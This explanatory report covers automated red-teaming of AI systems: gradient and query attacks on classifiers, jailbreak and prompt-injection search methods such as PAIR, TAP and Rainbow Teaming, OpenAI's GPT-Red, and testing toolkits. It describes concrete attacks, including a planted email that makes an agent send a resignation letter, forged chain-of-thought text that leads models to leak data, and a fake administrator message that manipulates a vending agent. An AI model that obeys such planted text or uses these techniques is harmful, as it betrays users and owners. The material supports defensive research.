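# Automated testing for vulnerabilities in AI systems and their effect on mission performance

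## AI vulnerabilities, red teams and mission effects

Automated vulnerability testing uses programs, often AI models themselves, to search for inputs or conditions that make an AI system fail. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make the system fail or act against its owner's purpose. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists several well-known failures in computer vision. Altered images have made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes, caused models to read stop signs as speed limit signs, and led recognition systems in high-security settings to misidentify people who wore glasses.

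An attacker rarely faces a model alone. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that chatbots, self-driving cars and AI agents (programs that take actions on a user's behalf) mostly consist of one or more models inside many layers of conventional software. The system under test is made up of the model, its sensors or tools, the software, and the people who use it. A tester can show that the model fails without knowing whether the failure would keep those people from doing their job. The effect on their job is harder to establish than the failure, and most of the disagreement about testing methods is ultimately about that effect.

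### How a weakness in a model differs from a software bug

Sinha and colleagues note that common software vulnerabilities tend to come from isolated mistakes, such as failing to sanitize user input or setting the wrong file permissions. A programmer can usually find the mistake, change a few lines of code and release a patch.

A model has no such lines, because its behaviour comes from the combined effect of a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts until the model's outputs fit the examples. When an image classifier misreads a sign, its developers often cannot explain why, and they cannot easily list the other signs it would misread. Some failures appear only for rare inputs, and Sinha and colleagues observe that testers often do not know how to find them. A vehicle detector might do well on ten thousand photographs but miss a truck it usually recognises when the truck is under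 one particular pattern of shade.

Vulnerabilities in AI systems are also harder to repair. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the two attacks. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the user's data apart from the commands so that the database engine never confuses them. A language model receives instructions and data as a single run of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and nothing in that process separates the instructions from the data. Developers can train the model to favour its owner's instructions, or they can mark outside text as data, but both measures only make an attack less likely to succeed. David C thinks there is a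 good chance that no complete fix will ever exist. Vassilev and colleagues make the broader point that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no security proofs comparable to those behind some modern cryptography, so defences rest largely on the fact that they seem to work in practice.

A language model's output can vary between attempts, so an attack that fails once may succeed later. If each attempt is independent and has the same probability *p* of success, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For example, an attack that works one time in twenty has about a 72% chance of working at least once in 25 attempts.

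*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests in which staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tried to divert an AI agent to five unwanted tasks, such as sending a login code to a stranger. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt at each task, and 80% of the time with 25 attempts. If every attempt had had the same independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would have succeeded almost every time, so in some scenarios the attack must have had little chance however often the testers repeated it. The agent ran on a model from October 2024, and the percentages do not carry over to current models, but testing an attack only once can still understate the risk.

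CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once. With so many attempts, this shows little more than that no model was immune. The success rate of attacks differed sharply between models.

The contrast with software has limits. Sinha and colleagues name two conventional flaws that nobody can patch in general: Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, and the insecure protocol that routes traffic between the networks of the internet. They conclude that AI testing is a branch of ordinary security testing, since attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether that is a model or a password. They also set out the opposing view, that AI differs in kind from other software and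 needs its own reporting centres and rules for rewarding people who find flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of vendors' disclosure policies, found that 82% of vendors had no policy specific to AI, and that a finding was more likely to fall outside a vendor's rules if the rules described it with a word like "jailbreak".

According to *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), a conventional security flaw can give attackers a way to reach the model, and a weakness in the model can make a conventional breach worse. For instance, a stolen password might let an intruder tamper with training data.

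### Attacks, access and scores

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misreads it, such as a stop sign with stickers that make a car's camera report a speed limit. The term covers attacks on a finished model, while Vassilev and colleagues use "poisoning" for attacks on the training.

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. For example, a user might get an answer to a forbidden request by presenting it as part of a story. Prompt injection diverts an AI agent from its user's task through instructions hidden in material the agent reads. In David C's example, a job applicant puts invisible text in a CV, telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, but here the applicant attacks the user, the recruiter, without accessing the recruiter's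 system. Vassilev and colleagues call this form "indirect" prompt injection because their glossary also has a direct form, in which the user types the instructions.

Testers have different levels of access to a model. White-box testers can see its internals. With a copy of an image classifier, for example, they can calculate which pixels most affect its classification. Black-box testers see only inputs and outputs, as when they upload altered photographs to a website and read the labels it returns. Vassilev and colleagues justify white-box tests as a check against the worst possible adversary, and consider black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that every user has. Gray-box cases fall between the two, such as an attacker who knows a model's design but not its learned parameters.

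The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that count as successes. If 30 of 200 prompts get a forbidden answer, the rate is 15%. Something has to decide which answers count, and that is the judge: a person, a simple rule, a classifier or another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the judge as a function *J* that takes a response *R* and the prompt *P* that produced it, and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. For *n* attempts with one response each, the attack success rate is then

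(1/*n*) × [*J*(*R*₁, *P*₁) + … + *J*(*R*ₙ, *P*ₙ)].

The judge only approximates the criterion that testers care about, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks company policy, and the approximation can be poor. The simplest judge searches a response for phrases of refusal and counts any response without them as a successful attack. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, give the example of a model that, when asked for fake news, writes an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that the story is false. The phrase search finds no refusal and records a successful attack. The researchers ran eight judges from published studies on the same 520 responses from one model, and the attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One of them labelled the responses by hand and found a rate of 5.0%.

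### What a red team is

The standard definition of a red team predates the current interest in AI. The entry *red team* in NIST's security glossary describes "a group of people authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" on an organisation's defences. The team aims to improve security by demonstrating, in an operational environment, what a successful attack does and what works for the defenders. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) quotes this definition in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), which announces SABER, its programme for attacking AI-enabled military vehicles in realistic exercises.

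AI researchers use "red teaming" more loosely. The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues defines AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often by adversarial methods. Unlike the older definition, this one doesn't require people, an operational environment or a demonstrated impact. It therefore covers a program that sends ten thousand prompts to a model overnight and counts the bad answers, which would fall well short of the older definition.

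The literature shows the same gap. An earlier review examined 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cybersecurity red teaming, and Sinha and colleagues plot what those papers covered. Every AI paper described a team attacking a model, but none reported planning the engagement, scanning the target or exploiting conventional flaws. None of the cybersecurity papers described a team attacking an AI component.

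Here, "automated red teaming" means that a program generates, runs and scores the attacks, and "expert red teaming" means that skilled people choose and adapt them, with or without tools.

### From altered input to mission outcome

The US Department of Defense (DoD) glossary entry *Mission* defines a mission as a task together with its purpose. For testing, the purpose must be measurable. An AI system's mission is thus the task its owner fielded it to help accomplish, with a measurable outcome, and the mission effect of an attack is the change it causes in that outcome.

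An invented case shows how far apart a model's error and a mission effect can lie. A forest agency flies a survey drone over a closed reserve to find timber thieves' trucks, so that rangers can stop them on the way out. The measured outcome is the share of trucks that the rangers stop. The thieves cover a truck with a patterned tarpaulin, and the attack has to pass through four links:

1. Altered input: the pattern changes what the drone's camera records.
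2. Model error: the detector, which reports a vehicle when its confidence passes a set level, gives the truck too low a score.
3. System behaviour: the drone's software marks nothing on the map and flies on.
4. Mission outcome: no ranger sets out, and the truck leaves the reserve.

Any link can break. The first can break if wind folds the tarpaulin or the drone passes at an angle that spoils the pattern. The last can break if a ranger happens to be parked on the only road out. The agency has most control over the third link, where it can add a heat-sensing camera to pick up the warm engine or have an operator watch the video.

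Suppose the detector misses 10% of uncovered trucks and 80% of covered ones. The heat camera misses 30% of trucks, independently of the detector, and the operator misses half of the trucks that both instruments miss. Rangers stop every truck that the detector, camera or operator reports, and no others. All these numbers and the results in the table are made up.

| Equipment | Trucks stopped, no tarpaulin | Trucks stopped, tarpaulin | Mission effect |
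|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and detector only | 90% | 20% | −70 points |
| With heat camera | 97% | 76% | −21 points |
| With heat camera and operator | 98.5% | 88% | −10.5 points |
| The same, but the tarpaulin also blocks heat | 98.5% | 60% | −38.5 points |

The tarpaulin defeats the detector 80% of the time in all four rows, so a test of the detector alone would give the same result for each, even though the harm to the mission varies nearly sevenfold.

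The safeguards also depend on details that are easy to get wrong. If the software raises an alert only when both cameras agree, perhaps to reduce false alarms, an attacker needs to fool only one of them. An operator who sees only the frames the detector has flagged will never see the covered truck. The table's multiplication also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but the last row shows that an attacker can make them fail together with one thicker sheet. More generally, Sinha and colleagues write that proper controls can make a secure system out of insecure components, and that individually secure components can combine into a vulnerable system.

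An attack's success rate also does not measure its severity, and an attack that rarely works may still matter most to the mission. In CAISI's hijacking tests, the 57% average success rate covered both sending a harmless email to a stranger and stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom for them.

### Three views of how to test

One view is that machines should do most of the searching for vulnerabilities. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) argues that manual red teaming is slow, costly and hard to scale. Another view is that experts should lead, with tools in support, and the same review cites a study of 100 generative AI products that found human oversight indispensable. A third view is that only operational tests count, because laboratory attacks mostly assume a degree of control over data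 and models that DARPA warns an enemy in the field may not have. Operational tests assess the whole system against its mission, under conditions close to real use and with an active adversary.

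## The case for machine search, and how attack algorithms work

Advocates of using machines for most of the search start from the number of possible inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token messages. A hundred testers who each wrote 50 prompts a day would test little more than a million in a working year. No computer could try every possible message either, so the case for machines depends on guided search, in which a program uses the result of each attempt to choose the next one and can repeat this thousands of times overnight.

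Developers also need attacks as training material. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a post about a model trained to attack the company's other models, argues that human exercises cannot supply attacks in the volume and variety that training requires. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in the paper of the same name behind the post, add that models quickly overfit to small collections of attacks and stay vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. Fixed sets are also limited for testing. Srivastava and colleagues cite ASTRAL, a tool that generates test prompts automatically and exposed substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed sets did.

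The most ambitious claim is that automated attackers will keep up with the models they test. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker built on a frontier model and argues that it improves whenever the underlying models do. Criminals can use better models too, but OpenAI expects to stay ahead of them because its attacker can read the target's reasoning, which is not shown to outside users, and because the company has a lot of computing power for the search.

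In all the methods below, a program repeatedly proposes an input, runs the target on it, scores the result and uses the score to choose the next input. The methods differ in what they maximise, what access to the target they need and what resources the search uses.

### Gradient search

Gradient search comes from work on image classifiers. Training adjusts a model's numbers to reduce its loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. An attacker leaves the model alone and adjusts the image to increase the loss. If *f* is the model, *x* the image, *y* the correct label and *δ* the change to the image, the attacker tries to

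maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), with |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every pixel value *i*.

The limit *ε* keeps the altered picture looking the same to a person. The gradient *gᵢ* is the rate at which the loss rises as pixel value *i* increases, and a white-box tester can calculate all the gradients in one backward pass through the model. Changing each pixel value by a small amount *δᵢ* raises the loss by roughly the sum of *gᵢδᵢ* over all the pixel values. That sum is largest when every value moves by the full *ε* in whichever direction raises the loss, which gives a total rise of about *ε* times the sum of |*gᵢ*|. The Fast Gradient Sign Method takes this single step.

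A change to an image that is too small to notice can have a large effect on a model's output. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, each between 0 and 255. Suppose, for illustration, that moving a typical value by one level changes the loss by 0.00001. Moving every value by eight levels in the worst direction would then raise the loss by about 12. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so this increase would divide that probability by about 160,000.

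The calculation treats the loss as a straight line, which is accurate only for small changes. Projected Gradient Descent therefore takes many short steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and returning any pixel value that has passed the limit to that limit. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, count both methods among the foundations of the field and note that they need full access to the model. With that access, the search takes little computation, because each step requires one forward pass and one backward pass, and a few dozen steps are often enough.

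A limit of eight brightness levels suits a digital file but not the forest agency's trucks, because the thieves can print any colours on a tarpaulin. However, the printed pattern covers only part of the picture and has to work from many angles. A tester can include those conditions in the same formula by letting *δ* take any value inside one patch and averaging the loss over many simulated views.

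Text is harder to search this way because tokens are discrete, so a word cannot be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. The program therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, then runs the model on the shortlisted versions and keeps the best. The objective usually changes as well, to finding added text that makes a compliant reply more probable.

Dheekonda and colleagues credit a 2023 study by Zou and others with showing that text found this way on one model can also work on models from other families. That would let an attacker search on an open model and use the result on a closed one. Wallace and colleagues write that such techniques often need white-box access and many queries, and do not transfer easily to new models or settings. Both can be right if transfer sometimes works but is unreliable. Gradient search is still a basic tool for testing image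 models, but developers who test chatbots and agents increasingly use language models as the attackers. Wallace and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary.

### Search by queries alone

A tester who cannot see inside a classifier can still find out where its answers change. The decision boundary is the dividing line, among all possible images, between those that the classifier labels "truck" and those that it labels something else. The tester looks for the image *x*′ nearest to the original that falls on the wrong side:

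minimise the distance between *x*′ and *x*, with *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y*.

HopSkipJump, a method from 2020, starts with an image that the classifier already gets wrong, which can be random noise, and blends it with the photograph of the truck. It repeatedly halves the gap between a blend that the classifier gets right and one that it gets wrong, which locates the boundary to within a thousandth of the starting distance in ten queries. It then makes small random changes to the blend and asks for a label each time. It uses the changes that flip the label to estimate which way the boundary faces, takes a step in the most promising direction and blends towards the truck again. SimBA, from 2019, uses the classifier's confidence where the service reveals it. It tries one small change at a time and keeps those that reduce confidence in the correct label.

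The main drawback is the number of queries required. If each round took ten queries to find the boundary and another 100 to estimate its direction, 30 rounds would take 3,300 queries. These numbers are invented, but the gap between thousands of queries and a few dozen gradient steps is realistic. A public service can limit how many images a customer sends, and thousands of nearly identical images are easy to notice. Dheekonda and colleagues mention research on detecting such attacks from the pattern of inputs and outputs.

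An attacker may have no way to query a fielded system. The timber thieves cannot show the drone 3,300 photographs and read its answers. They could run the search only if they had a copy of the detector, or if the agency had bought a product that anyone can try online.

### Attackers that revise their prompts

Language models made another kind of search practical, because a program could now read a refusal and rewrite the request. Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), published in 2023, uses an attacker model, a target and a judge. The attacker writes a prompt, the target replies, and the judge scores how fully the reply meets the attacker's goal. The attacker then revises the prompt using the reply and the score. PAIR needs only black-box access to the target, and it searches for the prompt whose reply the judge scores highest. Each round takes roughly one call to each of the three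 models.

Imagine a shop whose support assistant knows an unreleased discount code and has instructions to keep it secret. A search might run as follows, with invented replies and scores out of ten:

| Round | What the attacker changes | What the target does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for the code directly | Refuses | 1 |
| 2 | Gives a business reason | Refuses, but confirms that a code exists | 4 |
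| 3 | Adds urgency | Refuses and cites the shop's policy | 2 |
| 4 | Drops the urgency and asks about the code's format | Describes the format | 7 |
| 5 | Asks for an example in that format | Prints the real code | 10 |

The lower score in round 3 is useful because the attacker can stop using urgency and return to what worked in round 2. A judge that only checked for a refusal would have scored the first three rounds the same, leaving the attacker with little information to guide its next attempt. The search also depends on the judge's accuracy, since the attacker will pursue whatever earns a high score.

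A single line of revisions can get stuck on a poor idea. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) writes several revisions of each prompt, drops any that stray from the goal, sends the rest to the target, and keeps only the best for the next round. With three revisions of every prompt, five rounds without pruning would produce 363 prompts. Keeping at most four prompts after each round limits the total to 48.

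Wallace and colleagues tested how much it helps an attacker to revise its attempts. They gave a language model a fixed number of calls to a target and asked it to make the target break an instruction from a higher-priority message. In one version the attempts were independent, and in the other the model could see the result of each attempt before making the next. Revision succeeded more often for the same number of calls, and its advantage was largest when there were many calls. The earlier formula for repeated attempts assumes a constant chance of success *p*, but an attacker that revises well raises *p* as it goes, so the formula can understate what a persistent attacker would achieve.

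PAIR and TAP are still in use, and several toolkits include them. The attackers that OpenAI now builds have more tools, which let them save drafts in files and write code that tests many versions at once. They also receive much more feedback than a score, including a record of what the target did.

### Filling a grid of attacks

When a program searches for the highest-scoring attack, the score does not reward finding a second kind once one works, so the program may return a thousand versions of the same attack. A model trained only on those versions will resist that kind of attack and perhaps little else.

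Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method that Dheekonda and colleagues describe as quality-diversity search, looks for many different failures instead. The tester sets up a grid, with kinds of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other. The program takes a prompt from one cell, has a language model rewrite it to suit another cell, and runs it on the target. If the new prompt does better than the one already in that cell, it takes its place. The search needs only black-box access, and tries to maximise

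the sum, over all cells *c*, of the best score found so far in *c*.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1. An attacker with a thousand prompts in a single cell, the best scoring 0.9, has a total of 0.9. Another attacker with 40 filled cells and a best score of 0.6 in each has a total of 24. The second result is more useful to a developer who wants to know where a model is weak, even though its best attacks are weaker.

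Finding varied attacks takes many calls, because the program has to keep trying cells where it has had little success. People also choose the rows and columns, so the program will not report that a whole category is missing. A full grid is evidence of coverage only for the kinds of attack its designers thought of.

### Attackers that learn

The attackers described so far may use results from earlier in a search, but their weights stay fixed. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker's weights. The attacker makes an attempt and receives a reward if it succeeds, and training then adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The aim is to maximise the average reward across many goals and targets. Most of the computation happens before testing begins, and the trained attacker can then apply what it has learned to a target it was not trained on.

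OpenAI wrote that automated red teamers often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that did not work. OpenAI's *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposed a remedy. Its method used a language model to brainstorm a wide range of goals before training the attacker. The goals supplied the variety, so the training could focus on making attacks succeed.

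By December 2025, OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker against its Atlas browser agent, which can click, type and read email on a user's behalf. The attacker drafted a prompt injection and sent it to a simulator, which returned the full reasoning and actions the agent would produce if it came across the text. The attacker revised and retested the draft several times before committing to a final version. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because it can handle long harmful tasks, where a reward may arrive only after dozens of steps.

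In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI says the attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports, and that the company used the findings to train a new version of the agent. The post doesn't report how often the attacker succeeded or how much the new version improved.

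Google has also tested its Gemini models for prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues group a 2025 paper on that work with earlier studies that either prompted an existing model to attack or trained an attacker on narrow goals in a few settings. Christopher Choquette-Choo and Milad Nasr worked on both GPT-Red and the Gemini paper, so the comparison is at least well informed. It concerns the breadth of the training and does not establish whose models are harder to attack.

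### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red is the broadest attacker of this kind that a developer has described in detail. The Atlas attacker targeted a browser agent, while GPT-Red trained on web browsing, email and calendars, calls to software functions, and programming tasks. It trained against a group of models that were learning to defend themselves, which researchers call self-play. As each side improves, it gives the other harder practice.

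One round of training works like this:

1. The program picks a task, a defender model, a place for the attack and a goal. The place might be the body of one email, and the goal might be to get private data sent to an outsider.
2. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the text that it is allowed to replace. It drafts an attack.
3. It tries the draft on the defender, studies the result and revises, within a limited number of queries. It then submits a final version.
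4. Automatic checks reject an attack that breaks the rules, and GPT-Red gets no reward for it.
5. The program inserts the final attack and lets the defender carry on. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defender has to complete the task because otherwise it could win by doing nothing. The rules in step 4 stop GPT-Red from winning by changing something a real attacker could not reach. GPT-Red can alter a single tool result or a small set of unprivileged files, but not, for example, the user's standing instructions to the agent.

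Wallace and colleagues describe this as black-box access, but GPT-Red often gets more information than that term suggests. It may receive the defender's whole run after an attack, and often the probabilities the defender assigned to each token. An outsider attacking a finished product would usually have less information.

OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, with about as much computing power as it had recently used for reinforcement learning on its production models. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run. GPT-Red trained against OpenAI's earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5, and the company uses it only internally.

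In smaller experiments, the attacker and defender adapted to each other. The attacker's success rate fell when the defender learned to resist a strategy, and recovered when the attacker found another. The attacker started with simple attempts to override instructions and later used more complicated attacks. Later versions of the attacker were nearly always better at breaking every version of the defender. When only the attacker trained, it did well against the defender it had practised on and worse against others.

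In early runs with one defender, the attacker often ended up repeating a narrow class of attacks, the problem Rainbow Teaming's grid is meant to solve. The researchers got more variety by adding defenders with different strengths. After they trained an attacker against nine fixed models, its successful attacks on one model did not always work on the other eight, which suggests it had learned to look for each model's weaknesses. People did not have to name the kinds of attack beforehand, as they would for a grid, but they still chose the tasks, the goals and the places where an attack could go.

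### What GPT-Red could break

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a 2025 contest in which people had tried to hijack AI agents. With GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human contestants in 13%. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker. It did about as well as people when it could not query the target and considerably better when it could, so access to the target explains some of GPT-Red's lead and training explains the rest. The researchers caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

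In a separate test of ten tasks, the attacker had to get private data out of a programming agent. GPT-Red and the untrained GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones. Each attacker had three runs, so the result is suggestive but not very precise.

The most realistic test was against Vendy, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Andon Labs, a company that tests how well agents do real jobs, built Vendy to talk to customers, set prices and order stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulation. It then attacked the real agent with a message made to look as if it came from a trusted administrator. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, getting Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

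This test comes closer to measuring a mission effect than GPT-Red's other tests, because prices and orders matter to the machine's owner. But OpenAI reports only whether the attacks worked. The owner would also want to know how much money the machine lost, and whether staff would have noticed the price before anyone bought the item. One machine in a developer's own office is also a small sample.

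### The fake chain of thought

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. GPT-Red learned to write text that resembled the defender's own chain of thought and to plant it in material such as a search result. In one example, the planted text cited a policy that did not exist, reasoned from it, and ended with an instruction to send out the user's simulated data. The defender treated the reasoning as its own and followed the instruction. OpenAI called this a novel class of attack. The attack succeeded against GPT-5.1 about 95% of the time.

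After MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reported the discovery, an independent team told the magazine that it had developed a very similar attack at around the same time, as part of a winning entry in a contest run by OpenAI. OpenAI replied that GPT-Red had found its version before the team first mentioned theirs in a blog post, and updated its paper to acknowledge the team's work.

The public record does not show whether the outside team or GPT-Red found the attack first. Contest entries were due by 26 August 2025 (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025). ndurner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* describes an entry by Charles Ye and Jasmine C., with "CoT Forgery" in its title, as adding made-up deliberations about an invented policy. The outside team therefore appears to have had the attack by that August. OpenAI's paper gives no date for GPT-Red's discovery.

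The outside team's paper, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), does more to explain the attack. A model receives the user's words, tool outputs and its own reasoning as a single run of text, divided by tags. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell argue that the model relies more on how a passage sounds than on its tag, so a passage written in the style of the model's reasoning gets the same trust as that reasoning.

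The researchers had a second language model write the forged reasoning, and made one attempt per request with no revision. On a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, ordinary jailbreaks had almost never worked against six OpenAI models. The forged reasoning worked about 60% of the time on average, and 17% to 52% of the time on the GPT-5 models. When the researchers hid it in a web page that an agent had to summarise, the agent uploaded a secret file in 56% to 70% of attempts, depending on the model.

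Two further experiments support their explanation. Absurd arguments, such as one that permitted a drug recipe because the user was wearing green, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. The models' compliance evidently did not depend on whether the argument made sense. When the researchers kept the argument but changed its style, success fell from 61% to 10%.

They also trained a simple classifier on models' internal activity to measure how strongly a model represented a passage as its own reasoning. The classifier had learned only from neutral text in different tags, but it gave high scores to text in the style of reasoning, both when the researchers removed the tags and when they put the text inside the user's tags. Attacks succeeded more often when scores were higher. The pattern extended to ordinary prompt injection, in which the planted text imitates a user.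 Across 1,000 attempts to steal data, the success rate rose from 2% where the model was least confused about the text's source to 70% where it was most confused.

GPT-Red found the attack by trial and reward during a large training run, without anyone needing to suspect that it existed. The outside team had an idea about why models trust certain text, and needed only an ordinary language model to exploit it. The episode supports OpenAI's claim that machine search can find serious and unfamiliar attacks. It also shows that people without a comparable budget can find them, which makes it harder to assume that a developer's computing power will keep it ahead of outsiders.

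### Training against what the attacker finds

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had helped train previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the post. GPT-5.6 was much harder to attack than its predecessors, but the size of the measured improvement depends heavily on which attacks were used.

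| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% | OpenAI |
| Human attacks from the 2025 contest | 0%, after correction of one grading error | Wallace and colleagues |
| GPT-Red's own attacks in the contest scenarios | Under 4% | Wallace and colleagues |
| Fake chains of thought | 4.1% | Wallace and colleagues |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Under 23% | MIT Technology Review |
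| Attacks and settings that OpenAI kept out of training | From 11% to almost 50% | Wallace and colleagues |

The low figures are mostly for attacks similar to those in the model's training, or for old human attacks that cannot adapt to a new target. The last row is a better guide to how the model would do against an unfamiliar attacker. For these tests, OpenAI held back from training the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, whole collections of tasks, and everything to do with programming agents. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in its best result. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that some of the remaining failures may be scoring mistakes. The tests were also of the model alone, and a finished product may have other safeguards.

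A model can become harder to attack simply by refusing more requests. OpenAI says it checked for this and found that GPT-5.6's ordinary capabilities were unaffected, though its post does not give the results.

Jasmine Cui, a member of the outside team, doubts that this kind of training can solve the problem. In *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, she says it amounts to giving a model a list of things not to do, and no list is complete. In their own account of the research, Ye and colleagues say a model might resist a planted command because the command resembles a familiar attack, or because the model treats web pages as having no authority to give orders. Only the second would protect it against new attacks. They think newer models mostly block forged reasoning by learning to reject reasoning that does not sound like their own, which does not fix the underlying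 confusion.

OpenAI's held-back tests count against the strictest version of Cui's objection, because a model that had memorised a list would not resist so many unfamiliar attacks. The tests don't show that GPT-5.6 can tell who is speaking. Nearly all the attacks in them also came from GPT-Red, so they may share patterns that GPT-5.6 learned to recognise. An attacker built by someone else, on a different model and with different goals, would be a better test.

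OpenAI admits that GPT-Red also has gaps. It has had less training on images, jailbreaks and attacks that develop over a conversation, and MIT Technology Review notes that human attackers would have few problems with attacks of that last kind. OpenAI still employs human red teams. One way it combines the two is to have GPT-Red search for all the variations of an attack that a person has found.

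## Toolkits and agent-run testing pipelines

OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally, but anyone can download an open toolkit that packages published attacks such as PAIR and TAP. Besides running the attack, a tester has to define its goal, connect it to the target, decide which replies count as failures and keep a record that others can check. Toolkits supply code for these steps, which together form a pipeline.

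### The stages of a pipeline

In the earlier example of the shop assistant with a secret discount code, the owner wants to know whether a customer could get the assistant to reveal it.

| Stage | What happens in the shop test | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The owner states the outcome to test for: the assistant reveals the code | A description of success, for the attack and the judge |
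| Target connector | The program opens a conversation with the assistant | A channel for messages and replies |
| Attack | An algorithm writes the next message | A draft |
| Transform | The program rewords, translates or encodes the draft | The altered message |
| Execution | The program sends the message and waits, retrying if the connection fails | The message and the reply |
| Judge | A rule checks the reply for the code | A score, which goes back to the attack |
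| Log | The program stores the messages, replies, scores and settings | A full record |
| Report | The program groups the successful attempts | Findings for the owner |

The stages from attack to judge repeat until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out. The judge is easy to build here because the owner knows the secret and can search the system's output for it. A goal such as "gives dangerous advice" is much harder to judge automatically.

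The connector determines what the test covers. The results include the shop's own instructions, filters and ordering software if the connector types into the shop's web page, but not if it sends messages straight to the language model. Microsoft's *PyRIT* has connectors for hosted models and for complete applications, which it reaches over the web or by controlling a browser. A target doesn't have to reply. Microsoft's guide to PyRIT's architecture describes how a test of prompt injection can target both a storage account, where the program leaves a document, and a model that reads the document later.

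Testing toolkits include transforms because developers do most of their safety training on ordinary English. A model may therefore refuse a plain request but answer it in another language or in Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Dheekonda and colleagues separate fixed transforms, such as encodings, from those that need a language model, such as translation or rewriting in a different persona. Fixed transforms are fast and give the same result every time, but the others produce messages closer to what a real attacker might write.

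A more capable model can be more vulnerable to transformed prompts, such as encoded ones. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* includes results for encoded attacks on an old GPT-3 variant and on ChatGPT, which was much more susceptible. The older model presumably failed to decode most of the messages.

Transforms also multiply the number of combinations to test. Ten goals, five attacks and 20 transforms make 1,000 combinations, or 19,000 if the tester applies two different transforms in a row and their order matters. The log has to record which combination produced each message, or nobody will be able to reproduce the finding.

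A pipeline for classifiers has the same stages. If the forest agency tested its truck detector, the goal would be to make it miss a truck, the attack would generate changes to the pattern on the tarpaulin, and the judge would check the detector's label and the size of the change.

### From classifier libraries to PyRIT

The first widely used toolkits were for classifiers. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a Python library of attacks. In 2021, Microsoft released Counterfit, which runs such attacks from a single tool. According to Dheekonda and colleagues, Counterfit handles images, text, audio and tables, and offers gradient attacks as well as attacks that only query the model. Operators still have to know the attack families and tune the settings for each type of data.

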